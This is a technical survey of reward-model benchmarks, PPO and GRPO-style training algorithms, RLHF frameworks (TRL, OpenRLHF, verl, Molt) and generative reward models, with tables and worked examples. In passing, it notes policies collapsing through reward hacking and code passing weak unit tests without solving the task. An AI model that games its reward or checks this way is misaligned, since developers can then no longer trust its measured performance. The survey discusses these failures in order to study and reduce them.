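RewardBench 2 may still improve on its predecessor here. The paper gives best-of-16 results and scores on several benchmarks for 17 of the reward models, including three that the researchers deliberately ruined by training them on swapped labels. Among the other 14, best-of-16 results correlate at 0.65 with RewardBench 2 scores and at 0.43 with scores on the original. This is weak evidence, because there are only 14 reward models and several are near-copies.

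Nathan Lambert, who worked on both benchmarks, recommended this use in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*. He said that people choosing a model for inference-time scaling or data filtering can pick the best one for their domain and see correlated performance. The best-of-16 study supports this for inference-time scaling. It didn't test data filtering, though picking the best of several responses for a training set is a similar task.

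### Seventeen PPO runs

For the second test, the researchers used each of the same 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. Every run started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, used prompts from the Tülu preference data, and had a KL coefficient of 0.05. The researchers averaged each policy's results over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version of Tülu 3 8B trained with DPO on the Tülu preference data scored 60.3.

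| Reward model built on | Preference data | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT or RL) | Tülu and Skywork | 3 | 64.9–68.5 | 51.7–53.8 | 59.8–60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 6 | 49.8–60.0 | 48.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, labels swapped | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 2 | 72.1–72.6 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |
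| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 1 | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The first two rows contain nine reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5. The policies trained with them scored within 1.2 points of one another, close to the DPO result. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored 55.5. The reward model that scored 49.8 was trained for three passes at too high a learning rate, yet its policy reached 60.2. Across the nine, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is −0.26, which amounts to no relationship for so few runs with such similar results.

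Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest score, 72.6, was also the best at best-of-16 sampling. The policy trained with it reached 54.5, just 0.4 points above its starting score.

The overall correlation depends on which reward models are included. Across all 17 runs, it is 0.72. Without the three reward models trained on swapped labels, it is −0.72, because the highest scorers happen to be built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Neither number would be a good guide for a developer choosing from a different set of reward models. The results do support using the benchmark to reject very poor reward models, as Wen and colleagues had concluded about accuracy.

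Other benchmarks had the same problem. On the original RewardBench, the three Llama-based reward models scored about 89, while the reward model used to train the best policy scored 76.2.

The flat stretch in the middle may partly come from how the researchers reported results. They tried several PPO settings and used each run's best checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved partway through training. This raises every result and hides what happens later, so a policy that peaked early and then collapsed through reward hacking could look as good as one that improved steadily. If better reward models mainly delay that collapse, as Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest, this study would have missed much of their advantage.

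The average over nine tests may also conceal differences in single skills, as the average in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* did.

### How much lineage matters

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model used for PPO should come from the same line of trained models as the policy. Their table contains two fairly clean comparisons, in which the data, learning rate and number of passes are the same.

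| Preference data | Reward model built on Tülu 3 8B SFT | Reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 59.5 and 60.3 | 56.4 |
| Tülu and Skywork | 60.4 | 54.5 and 55.8 |

Cells with two results show two reward models with the same listed settings, and the difference between them gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. These differences are 0.8 and 1.3 points, compared with 3 to 6 points between columns, so the effect is probably real in this setup.

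Its size is surprising because Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained model and differ only in their later training. Sharing a model family is evidently not enough. However, the two reward models built on Tülu 3 8B after its final reinforcement learning stage gave 59.8 and 59.9, so using a different stage of the same model's training seems to be harmless.

The evidence for matching the prompts is weaker. Reward models trained only on Skywork data gave 57.0 and 58.5, compared with about 60 for those trained on Tülu data, and the higher Skywork result is only a point below the lowest Tülu result. The datasets also differ in their responses and labels, so the prompts may not be the cause. The Tülu data includes responses from Tülu 3 8B SFT, the policy whose outputs the reward models later score, which could also explain the difference.

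Nobody has shown why lineage has this effect. One possible cause is that reward models favor familiar text. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. With both training datasets, reward models that shared a base model ranked that model's responses somewhat higher than other reward models did. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tülu policy toward Llama's style instead of better answers.

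In the best-of-16 results, Llama-based reward models picked better responses from Tülu 3 8B SFT than any of the other reward models did, which rules out the possibility that they can't judge Tülu's writing. The problem must arise as training changes the policy, or because PPO uses the size of the scores as well as their order.

A difference in the scale of the scores could produce this pattern. If the Llama-based reward models give more widely spread scores, the same KL coefficient restrains the policy less. The researchers found the same gap when they repeated these runs with a lower coefficient of 0.0325, so it is unlikely that the penalty was too strong. If the penalty was too weak, lowering the coefficient could not have helped, and a run with a higher one would be a more useful test. The value model is another possible cause, since it usually starts from the reward model and its lineage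 therefore changes too.

It is also unclear how far the finding extends. All 17 runs started from the same policy. Malik and colleagues used only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. This excluded Qwen and Gemma reward models, which are the least related to the policy.

The earlier DPO experiment from Berkeley doesn't follow this pattern. A reward model based on InternLM2 7B, an unrelated model, improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B did not. Since that experiment used only responses written before training, lineage may matter mainly when the policy generates new responses during training.

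### Copying the recipe

Malik and colleagues recommend that developers who use PPO apply the recipe behind a top reward model to their own starting model, instead of downloading the finished reward model. Their experiments support one of the two parts of this advice much better than the other.

There is good evidence in this setup for avoiding a ready-made reward model from a different model line than the policy. The top scorer among the 17 reward models was trained for one pass over both datasets at a learning rate of 0.000003. Applying the same recipe to Tülu 3 8B SFT lowered the reward model's score from 72.6 to 68.0 but raised the policy's result from 54.5 to 60.4.

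There is little evidence that the recipe has to be one of the top-scoring ones. Six reward models trained only on Tülu data scored from 49.8 to 60.0 but led to equally good policies. A developer who ignored the leaderboard and trained a reward model on the preference data at hand, starting from the same model as the policy, would have done just as well.

Copying a leading model's training recipe unchanged can produce a worse policy. The Skywork data had produced the leading models on the original RewardBench. Training Tülu 3 8B SFT on that data alone gave a higher RewardBench 2 score than any of the six Tülu-only recipes, but a worse policy than all six. Adding the Tülu data fixed this, so a copied recipe probably needs preference data that suits the policy and its training prompts. None of the 17 runs used the recipe behind Skywork-Reward-V2 or any of the other models now at the top.

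## 2025 to 2026: frameworks for training without a value model

The PPO runs in the RewardBench 2 study used all four models. By then many developers had moved to algorithms that need no value model. The best known is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, according to Hugging Face's package page for the library, *TRL*. For maths and code, developers often replaced the reward model too, using a *verifiable reward* that comes from a fixed check, such as matching a known answer or passing a unit test.

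Training without a value model mainly changes how the software determines whether a reward is good for a given prompt. The policy still generates responses, which are scored and used to update it.

### Three replacements for the value model

Where PPO compares a reward with the value model's prediction, GRPO compares it with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. For G responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

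$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose a reward model scores four responses to a prompt 3, 2, 2 and 1. GRPO subtracts the average, 2, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, 0.71, which gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update then uses PPO's clipped objective. Without a value model to estimate a separate advantage for each token, GRPO gives every token in a response the same one, so every step of a long solution gets equal credit for a correct answer.

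RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each response with the average of the *other* responses. The best response in the example gets 3 − 5/3 = 1.33, the middle two get 0, and the worst gets −1.33. Leaving out a response's own reward changes less than it might seem to, because

$$r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

For a fixed group size, RLOO's advantage is GRPO's numerator times a constant. More importantly, RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With eight responses and rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO gives a correct response an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only correct one and 1 if four are correct. RLOO gives 1 and 0.57. Dividing therefore puts extra weight on prompts where success or failure is rare. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

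REINFORCE++ uses the average reward of the whole batch as its baseline, so it can work with a single response per prompt. This is a problem with learned reward models, because their scores can have a different arbitrary offset for each prompt, which a batch-wide average doesn't remove. The table leaves out the KL penalty and adds a second prompt whose scores are all 10 points higher.

| Response | Reward | GRPO | RLOO | REINFORCE++ |
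|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, best | 3 | 1.41 | 1.33 | −0.79 |
| Prompt A, middle two | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Prompt A, worst | 1 | −1.41 | −1.33 | −1.19 |
| Prompt B, best | 13 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Prompt B, middle two | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Prompt B, worst | 11 | −1.41 | −1.33 | 0.79 |

REINFORCE++ would discourage the best response to prompt A and encourage the worst response to prompt B. An offset of 10 is extreme, but smaller offsets distort the advantages in the same way. A variant, REINFORCE++-baseline, subtracts the average for each prompt and then divides by the standard deviation of the batch. In this example, it gives the same numbers as GRPO. OpenRLHF recommends the variant for verifiable rewards, but the recommendation is not independent, because Jian Hu, who proposed REINFORCE++, is also the OpenRLHF paper's lead author.

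Verifiable rewards have no arbitrary offset, but prompts still differ in difficulty. If the responses to a prompt are all wrong or all right, GRPO and RLOO give each an advantage of 0, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. OpenRLHF has an option to filter out such prompts. Hugging Face plans to add a warning to TRL for groups whose rewards hardly vary, a condition that slows training even when a reward model ranks responses perfectly.

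Training with the same reward models under GRPO, which has no value model, would also test whether the value model caused the lineage effect in the RewardBench 2 study. If the same pattern appeared, the value model would not be the cause.

### What the smaller loop saves

The 16-byte rule from the earlier memory table gives these totals for models of 7 billion parameters:

| Setup | Models in memory | Memory |
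|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, value, reference, reward | 252 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy, reference, reward | 140 GB |
| GRPO with a verifiable reward | Policy, reference | 126 GB |
| The same without a KL penalty | Policy | 112 GB |

Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source libraries, estimates that dropping the value model saves about 50% of training memory. This agrees with the 44% here if one counts only the two models that PPO updates. Dropping the KL penalty as well is common, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets its coefficient to zero in the recipe for GSPO, a variant of GRPO.

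In place of a value model, GRPO needs a group of responses to every prompt, typically 8 to 32 according to the survey. A developer can keep the total number of responses fixed by training on fewer different prompts per step. For example, a batch of 512 responses can cover 512 prompts once or 64 prompts eight times.

Replacing the reward model saves only 14 GB, but it also removes the need to collect preferences, train a reward model on them, and run that model on every response during the policy's training. TRL's recipe for reproducing DeepSeek's R1-Zero replaces the reward model with two short functions, one that checks the answer and one that checks the format.

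A fixed check removes the reward model's errors but can have errors of its own. A program may pass a weak set of unit tests without solving the problem, and Hugging Face lists over-optimising the verifier among the failures it wants TRL to detect. The checking software can also break. Version 0.8.0 of verl fixed a maths checker whose scoring failed silently when it ran inside Ray's worker processes.

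### Where learned reward models remain

No program can check whether a summary is clear or advice is tactful, so open-ended tasks still need learned judgments, which the frameworks continue to support. The same release of verl added ordinary and generative reward models to its asynchronous trainer, and OpenRLHF's reward functions can combine a rule with a call to a judge model.

Learned models also score the intermediate steps of a solution. These *process reward models* could give a policy more detailed feedback than a single reward at the end, which would partly make up for GRPO's equal treatment of every token. Hugging Face warns that, with these models, rewards can no longer be assumed to take little compute. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 10 minutes to read 512 responses of 32,000 tokens on one H100 GPU running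 at 40% of its peak speed. This compute comes from using a learned model at all, since an ordinary reward model of the same size has to read the same tokens.

A third kind of feedback comes from a stronger model, the teacher, and needs neither a reward model nor a check. In *on-policy distillation*, the policy writes responses, the teacher supplies the probability it would have given each token, and the policy learns to match those probabilities. The training loop is almost the same as GRPO's, with the teacher replacing the scorer, and several of the surveyed libraries run both.

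### TRL v1.0 and the demotion of PPO

Hugging Face released TRL v1.0 on 31 March 2026. It divides the library into a stable part, where updates should not break existing code unless the major version changes, and an experimental part that may change at any time. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reward modelling, GRPO and RLOO are in the stable part. The PPO trainer, which the library began with, is in the experimental part.

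Hugging Face says other projects made the division necessary. Unsloth and Axolotl, two fine-tuning tools with thousands of users between them, build directly on TRL, so renaming a TRL argument could break them. New methods also appear faster than anyone can show that they deserve long-term support. According to Hugging Face, leaving them out would make TRL irrelevant within months, while promising stability for all of them would lead to repeated breakage when some turned out not to work.

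A method's place in TRL depends on how much people use it relative to how much work it takes to maintain. Hugging Face gives no separate reason for its decision on PPO, but this rule would explain it, because PPO requires coordinating more models than any stable method and many of its users have moved to GRPO.

The developers also explain why TRL's trainers share so little structure. Reward models seemed essential under PPO, became optional under DPO, and returned in GRPO training as verifiers, which can be ordinary functions. A general design built around the original reward model would have become outdated twice. Hugging Face once added a common interface for models that judge responses, but hardly anyone used it. The GRPO and RLOO trainers therefore duplicate large parts of their code almost line for line, which is practical because the algorithms differ so little.

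TRL went through twelve minor versions in five months and had reached version 1.12.0 by late August 2026. Version 1.11 moved a distillation trainer into the stable part of the library.

### OpenRLHF: agents, images and Molt

In OpenRLHF's original design, the policy answers each prompt once. An *agent* may instead run a program, read the error message and try again, so one rollout can contain many turns. OpenRLHF now runs all reinforcement learning through a common agent interface. In the single-turn mode, which covers 99% of uses according to the project, a developer supplies at most a reward function, which takes the prompts, the full texts and any reference answers and returns a reward for each response. In the multi-turn mode, the developer writes a `reset` function that starts the task and a `step` function that takes the policy's latest output and returns feedback, a reward and whether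 the task is over.

Both modes pass token IDs, not text, between generation and training. Converting tokens to text and back can produce different tokens, so the software would train the policy on tokens it never sampled. The algorithm is independent of the mode, so PPO, GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ all work with multi-turn agents.

OpenRLHF added asynchronous training in version 0.8.0 in May 2025. Version 0.10, released in April 2026, added image inputs, including screenshots that the environment returns partway through a task. In September 2026, OpenRLHF added FlashREINFORCE, which needs one rollout per prompt and uses the batch average as its baseline. It suits agent tasks with slow rollouts and results that a program can check. With a learned reward model, it would have the same problem with offsets as REINFORCE++. As of mid-October, the latest version was 0.11.2.

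OpenRLHF also promotes Molt as a new backend that can train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MOLT*, describe it as a separate framework that originated from OpenRLHF. They replaced DeepSpeed's ZeRO-3 because ZeRO-3 divides a model's storage among GPUs but not its computation. This is especially wasteful for *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, for each token.

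Molt can place different experts on different GPUs and split weight matrices and long sequences. Its example recipes use the same entry point, agent and algorithm for a 4-billion-parameter model on 8 GPUs and for the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, which takes 256 GPUs for training alone. Megatron, which verl uses for its largest models, also divides the computation but stores weights in its own layout, so each new family of models needs conversion code. Hu and colleagues report that Molt reaches 92% of the throughput of slime, a Megatron-based framework.

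Molt's reinforcement learning code is about 9,200 lines long, compared with 7,200 for OpenRLHF, 25,000 for slime and 62,000 for verl by the same count. The 2025 OpenRLHF paper reports a smaller gap between OpenRLHF and verl, perhaps because it counts different files. Hu and colleagues argue that a short codebase lets a researcher, or an AI coding agent, read everything before changing it. As evidence they list past changes, such as adding the GSPO loss, which took 34 lines in two files.

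### What verl offers now

verl has grown in the opposite direction. By mid-November 2026 its newest version was 0.9.1, and verl listed PPO, GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++, ReMax, DAPO and several other algorithms. It supports learned and verifiable rewards, images, and agents that call tools, and runs on NVIDIA, AMD and Ascend hardware. Developers can choose between several training and generation engines, and the project says it scales to 671 billion parameters and hundreds of GPUs.

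During 2026 the project moved much of its newer work into separate packages, including one for general agents, one for models that generate images, video or sound, and one for robots. Version 0.8.0, released in June, also retired older parts of the core and began warning users to switch from its main PPO script to a replacement. Developers with existing scripts therefore have more maintenance to do than users of TRL's stable trainers.

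The replacement moves responses and images through a separate data store called TransferQueue. In HybridFlow's design, a central program directs the GPUs, and it can become a bottleneck if all this data also passes through it. The release notes report a speedup of up to two times for multimodal training on 128 GPUs, while verl's *TransferQueue Data System* reports a gain of 49.1% on 128 H100s. The documentation doesn't define this gain, but the two figures would roughly agree if it were a cut in running time, which would nearly double the speed.

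### Generating and training at the same time

Reasoning models made generation an even larger part of the work. Hugging Face's survey estimates the time one H100 needs for a GRPO batch of 64 prompts with eight responses each:

| Tokens per response | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 8,000 | 11 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 32,000 | 45 minutes | 3.7 hours |

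Eight GPUs would reduce the longest time to about 28 minutes. These estimates assume that the GPU is always fully busy, which is optimistic because it may have only a few long responses left to finish at the end of a batch. GRPO makes the wait harder to avoid, since the software can't compute the advantages for a prompt until every response in its group is finished. Completion times vary even more for agents, because one may finish in seconds while another waits minutes for a tool.

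In *asynchronous* training, one set of GPUs continuously generates responses while another trains the model. The trainer takes batches from a buffer of finished responses and periodically sends new weights to the generating GPUs. When the two jobs share all GPUs, as in OpenRLHF's standard PPO example, they can't overlap like this.

Hugging Face overstates the evidence when it describes separate GPU pools as the solution everyone converged on. For its survey, it selected libraries built for asynchronous training, and the survey's tables list one of them, ART, as collecting all the responses before it trains. OpenRLHF isn't among the 16 libraries. When a reader asked why, one of the survey's writers replied that the list was a first pass and invited additions.

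The buffer makes some responses *stale*. If the trainer has made 12 updates and takes a response that the policy wrote after the tenth, the response is two updates old. Libraries deal with this in three ways, which they can combine:

- Limit the buffer, so that responses can't wait long. OpenRLHF's queue has a default size of 1, and a larger one allows staler data.
- Label each response with the version of the policy that wrote it and throw away those that are too old. This wastes the work of generating them.
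- Keep stale responses but correct their influence with *importance weights*.

An importance weight, like the ratio in PPO's objective, is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Suppose the older policy chose a token 20% of the time and the current one would choose it 30% of the time. In 100 samples from the older policy, the token appears about 20 times instead of 30, so each appearance gets a weight of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 to compensate. The correction is exact on average, but a few tokens with very large weights can dominate an update, so libraries limit the weights.

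OpenRLHF lets users set how the limit works. The example in its README uses a band from 0.5 to 5.0. For an invented response of four tokens:

| Token | Probability when sampled | Probability now | Weight | With clipping | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

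Clipping moves a weight to the nearest limit, so every token still counts. Masking removes tokens outside the band, on the reasoning that the two policies disagree too much about them. A third option tests the whole response, using the geometric mean of its weights. In this example the mean is 1.04, so the response passes even though two of its four tokens are far outside the band. One weight is too low and the other too high, so they offset each other in the mean. Users can also base the test on other measures of how far the two probabilities differ. In May 2026, OpenRLHF offered clipping, masking and the whole-response test as `tis`, `icepop` and `seq-mask-tis`. The current version has separate settings for the level, the method and the limits, so older commands may need changes.

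A related problem is that new weights can arrive before a response is finished. Most libraries wait for the response to finish or interrupt it. PipelineRL, from ServiceNow, swaps the weights between tokens and continues generating. OpenRLHF's *partial rollout* option pauses generation, loads the weights and resumes, which can leave tokens from both policies in one response. OpenRLHF suggests combining this option with token-level correction.

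Importance weights can't correct every mismatch between generation and training. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, while the trainer computes probabilities over the whole vocabulary. In a mixture-of-experts model, small rounding differences can also make the generation and training software select different experts for the same token. DeepSeek dealt with the second problem by recording the experts used in generation and reusing them in training. Hugging Face wrote in March 2026 that no open asynchronous library did this. verl 0.8.0 and Molt both included the feature by July.

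Hu and colleagues found that Molt completed 12,000 updates 2.40 times faster with asynchronous training than without it. Overlapping two stages can at most double the speed if each stage takes as long as before, so part of the gain probably comes from no longer waiting for the slowest agent in each batch. The figure measures updates per hour, so if stale responses make each update less useful, the policy will improve by less than 2.40 times as much per hour. OpenRLHF advises using shared GPUs for research and sensitive algorithms, and asynchronous training once a developer knows the recipe works.

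### How the frameworks compare

Hugging Face's post on TRL v1.0 compares nine libraries, with this information on methods, scale and downloads:

| Library | Preference methods | Reinforcement learning | Scale | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | DPO, KTO, ORPO and others | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | Several machines, no tensor parallelism | 3.0 million |
| OpenRLHF | DPO | PPO, REINFORCE++, GRPO, RLOO | Large, with Ray, DeepSpeed and vLLM | 3,600 |
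| verl | None | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++, DAPO and others | Tested at 671 billion parameters | 101,600 |
| PRIME-RL | None | Asynchronous, similar to GRPO | Large, with tensor and expert parallelism | Not given |
| PipelineRL | None | Asynchronous GRPO | No tensor parallelism in training | Not given |
| OAT | DPO, SimPO, IPO, XPO | PPO, GRPO, online DPO | Research scale | 218 |
| Tinker | User writes them | User writes them | Managed service | 363,300 |
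| LLaMA-Factory | DPO, KTO, ORPO | PPO, through TRL | No tensor parallelism | 25,600 |
| torchtune | DPO | PPO | Tensor parallelism | 370,900 |

TRL's developers made the comparison and chose its criteria. The comparison has a row for integration with Hugging Face's website, where TRL gets full marks, but none for training speed or asynchronous training, where other libraries were ahead. The developers say that TRL isn't the best on every measure, and name PipelineRL as a library built for maximum throughput.

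Some entries also became outdated quickly. The post lists OpenRLHF as not supporting models that take images, but OpenRLHF added that support in April, within weeks of the post's publication. OpenRLHF's documentation now also lists two variants of DPO.

Downloads are a poor measure of how many people train models with a library. They include automatic installations, and projects such as Unsloth and Axolotl install TRL as a dependency. TRL had about 30 times as many downloads as verl and over 800 times as many as OpenRLHF, but verl had the most GitHub stars of the three (20,200, against 17,800 for TRL and 9,200 for OpenRLHF).

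### Choosing a framework

TRL is the easiest framework to start with for anyone with one GPU or a small model. A GRPO run needs only a model, a dataset and a reward function, and the stable trainers are unlikely to change without warning. TRL is also a good choice for training a reward model, after changing the defaults for text length, learning rate and number of passes over the data. OpenRLHF's example suits training reward models on longer texts across several GPUs. verl can use a reward model in training, but its feature list doesn't include a trainer for one.

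For the classical four-model loop, OpenRLHF and verl are safer choices than TRL's experimental PPO trainer. OpenRLHF has the advantage when the reward model and the policy use different tokenizers, and its shorter code makes the algorithm easier for researchers to change. Molt offers a similar style for larger models, but it is much newer, so fewer teams have found its faults.

verl has the strongest published record for very large mixture-of-experts models and the widest choice of hardware, at the price of a larger codebase and more frequent breaking changes. Its range of engines matters most to teams that already depend on one of them.

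A team with its own training software may be better off connecting it to an existing framework. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model that its developers pretrained with their own code. They worried that a second implementation for reinforcement learning would behave slightly differently, so they attached their trainer to NVIDIA's NeMo RL without changing NeMo RL's code, and used the framework for GRPO with verifiable rewards.

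## 2025 to 2026: comparing reward models that write a judgment

Both verl and OpenRLHF can now take rewards from a language model that writes its reasons before giving a verdict. Such a *generative reward model* keeps the output layer that predicts the next token, and a short program extracts the preference or score from the text. The reward models in the earlier PPO studies are called *scalar* because they output only a number.

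Writing out a judgment lets a reward model solve a problem or check a claim before it gives a verdict, but it takes far more computation and makes benchmark scores harder to compare.

### How RM-R1 reaches a verdict

RM-R1 (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Its instructions depend on the kind of question. For maths, code and other reasoning questions, it solves the problem and then compares both responses with its solution. For chat and safety questions, it writes weighted criteria, justifies the weights, and applies the criteria to the responses.

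In one example from the RM-R1 paper, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The first response is a bare list of eleven symptoms, and the second explains seven. An earlier version of the model gave relevance 40% of the weight, had no criterion for accuracy, and chose the first response. RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% and chose the second, partly because the first listed vision loss, which its judgment labeled atypical. The second response is the intended answer, but vision loss is a known complication, so part of RM-R1's reason is doubtful.

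Training had two stages. In the first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote judgments for about 8,700 preference pairs. About a quarter reached the wrong verdict, and OpenAI's o3 rewrote those after being given the correct answers. Qwen 2.5 models then learned to imitate the resulting judgments. The second stage used GRPO on about 64,000 pairs, with the reward model as the policy. It wrote seven judgments for each pair, and each judgment received a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the label and −1 if not, regardless of the reasons it gave.

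To test whether writing out a judgment helps, Chen and colleagues trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model on the same set of about 9,000 pairs, one to imitate whole judgments and the other to give only the verdict.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Written judgment | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |

Writing made almost no difference on RewardBench and a clear one on RMB. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores to 91.4, 79.1 and 73.0.

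Another version of RM-R1 started from a Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It scored 83.9 on RM-Bench overall. In the hard setting, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, it scored 76.7, compared with 46.6 for the first 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. A model that works out the answer itself can rely less on style when judging responses.

### DeepSeek-GRM: scores and votes

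DeepSeek-GRM gives each response its own score from 1 to 10, so it can handle one response, two or many. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained it to write principles for judging responses to the question, then a critique of each response, then the scores. Without the principles, its average over four benchmark scores fell from 69.9 to 67.5.

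The researchers built the main version on Gemma 2 27B. They first trained it on judgments from a larger DeepSeek model, leaving out judgments with wrong scores and those on questions that were too easy. They then used GRPO, with a reward of 1 when the best response got the highest score and −1 otherwise, so a tie for first place counted as a failure. The KL penalty had to be fairly strong because, with a weak one, the model tended to collapse on parts of the benchmarks, such as RewardBench's chat pairs.

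A scalar model gives the same response the same score every time, but a generative one can judge it repeatedly and reach different scores. DeepSeek-GRM adds these scores up. Suppose three judgments give response A scores of 7, 8 and 7, and response B scores of 7, 7 and 6. The first judgment is a tie, but A has the higher total, 22 to 20. The researchers also trained a separate scalar model to predict which judgments are correct, and counted only the half it rated most likely to be correct.

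| Method | Average over four benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| One judgment, random sampling | 67.9 |
| One judgment, always the likeliest token | 69.9 |
| 32 judgments | 71.0 |
| 32 judgments, with the scalar filter | 72.8 |

Liu and colleagues report that voting and filtering add 4.9 points over the first row. The gain over the best single judgment is 2.9 points, and most of that comes from filtering.

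They also trained a Bradley-Terry model from the same base model, with whatever training data it could use. This tests the two designs more directly than comparing published models does.

| Benchmark | Bradley-Terry | DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 |
| PPE, human votes | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| PPE, correctness | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 |

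The scalar model did better than DeepSeek-GRM on human votes, the measure that best predicted the trained policies' performance in the Berkeley experiment. It also did better on correctness and on RMB's helpfulness items. It scored lower on RMB overall because of the harmlessness items, where it got 51.0% of the pairs right and DeepSeek-GRM got 76.1%.

The RewardBench figure for the scalar model may also be wrong. The model's four category scores in the paper's detailed results average 87.1. The paper lists another baseline at 87.1, but that baseline's category scores average 81.7. The paper has swapped either the two RewardBench figures or the two sets of category scores. If it swapped the figures, the scalar model's overall average is 70.0, and the generative model no longer leads.

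DeepSeek-GRM's low correctness score seems to come from failing to solve the problems. The score rose from 59.8 to 91.6 when the model was given a reference answer to compare with.

### What a judgment costs

An 8-billion-parameter scalar model takes about 0.13 seconds to read a 1,000-token response on an A100 GPU running at 40% of its peak speed. A 32-billion-parameter generative model must read 64 GB of weights for every token it writes, so a 1,000-token judgment takes at least 32 seconds at a memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second. The model can write many judgments at once in that time, but judgments can also be longer. RM-R1 may write up to 8,192 tokens, and its accuracy improved as Chen and colleagues raised the limit from 512.

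Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek acknowledge that this extra computation limits large-scale use in reinforcement learning. Running eight judgments in parallel adds little delay but produces eight times as much text. Chen and colleagues suggest that the policy could generate its next batch while the reward model judges the current one. This avoids the delay, but the reward model still occupies its GPUs, and the next batch is stale because the policy generates it before learning from the current one, as in asynchronous training.

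### Skywork-Reward-V2: more and better pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argued in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that poor data was limiting scalar models. They found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. Variants of their earlier 27-billion-parameter model with different loss functions did no better than the original on the average of seven benchmark scores.

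Chen and colleagues had found a serious flaw in that earlier model's public training data. In about 30% of it, the rejected responses consistently contained a chat-format marker that the chosen ones lacked. A reward model could learn to score responses by the marker instead of their quality.

For the new models, the Skywork team collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs, using search engines and running code where necessary. The team tested its current reward model on these pairs, then searched the unchecked pairs for similar ones. It added eight for each pair the model got wrong. For each pair the model got right, it added four if the model's confidence was 0.6 and one if it was 0.9. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples. After eight rounds, the team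 had about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered and relabelled the rest with no further human work.

The team trained eight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The table compares two of them with generative models, including J1, another model trained to judge. A dash means the sources give no score.

| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness |
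|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | 81.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 0.6B | Scalar | 85.2 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 65.3 | 68.3 |
| RM-R1 32B, from the R1-trained Qwen | Generative | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B, 32 filtered judgments | Generative | 90.4 | – | 70.3 | 67.2 | 63.2 |
| J1 Llama 70B | Generative | 93.3 | 82.7 | – | 66.3 | 72.9 |
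| GPT-4o | Generative | 86.7 | 73.1 | 73.8 | 67.7 | 67.1 |

The 8-billion-parameter scalar model leads on every benchmark except RM-Bench, where RM-R1 is ahead by 1.3 points and J1 by 0.1. The smallest model averages 70.9 over all seven scores, almost the same as the 71.2 of the earlier Skywork model, which has 45 times as many parameters.

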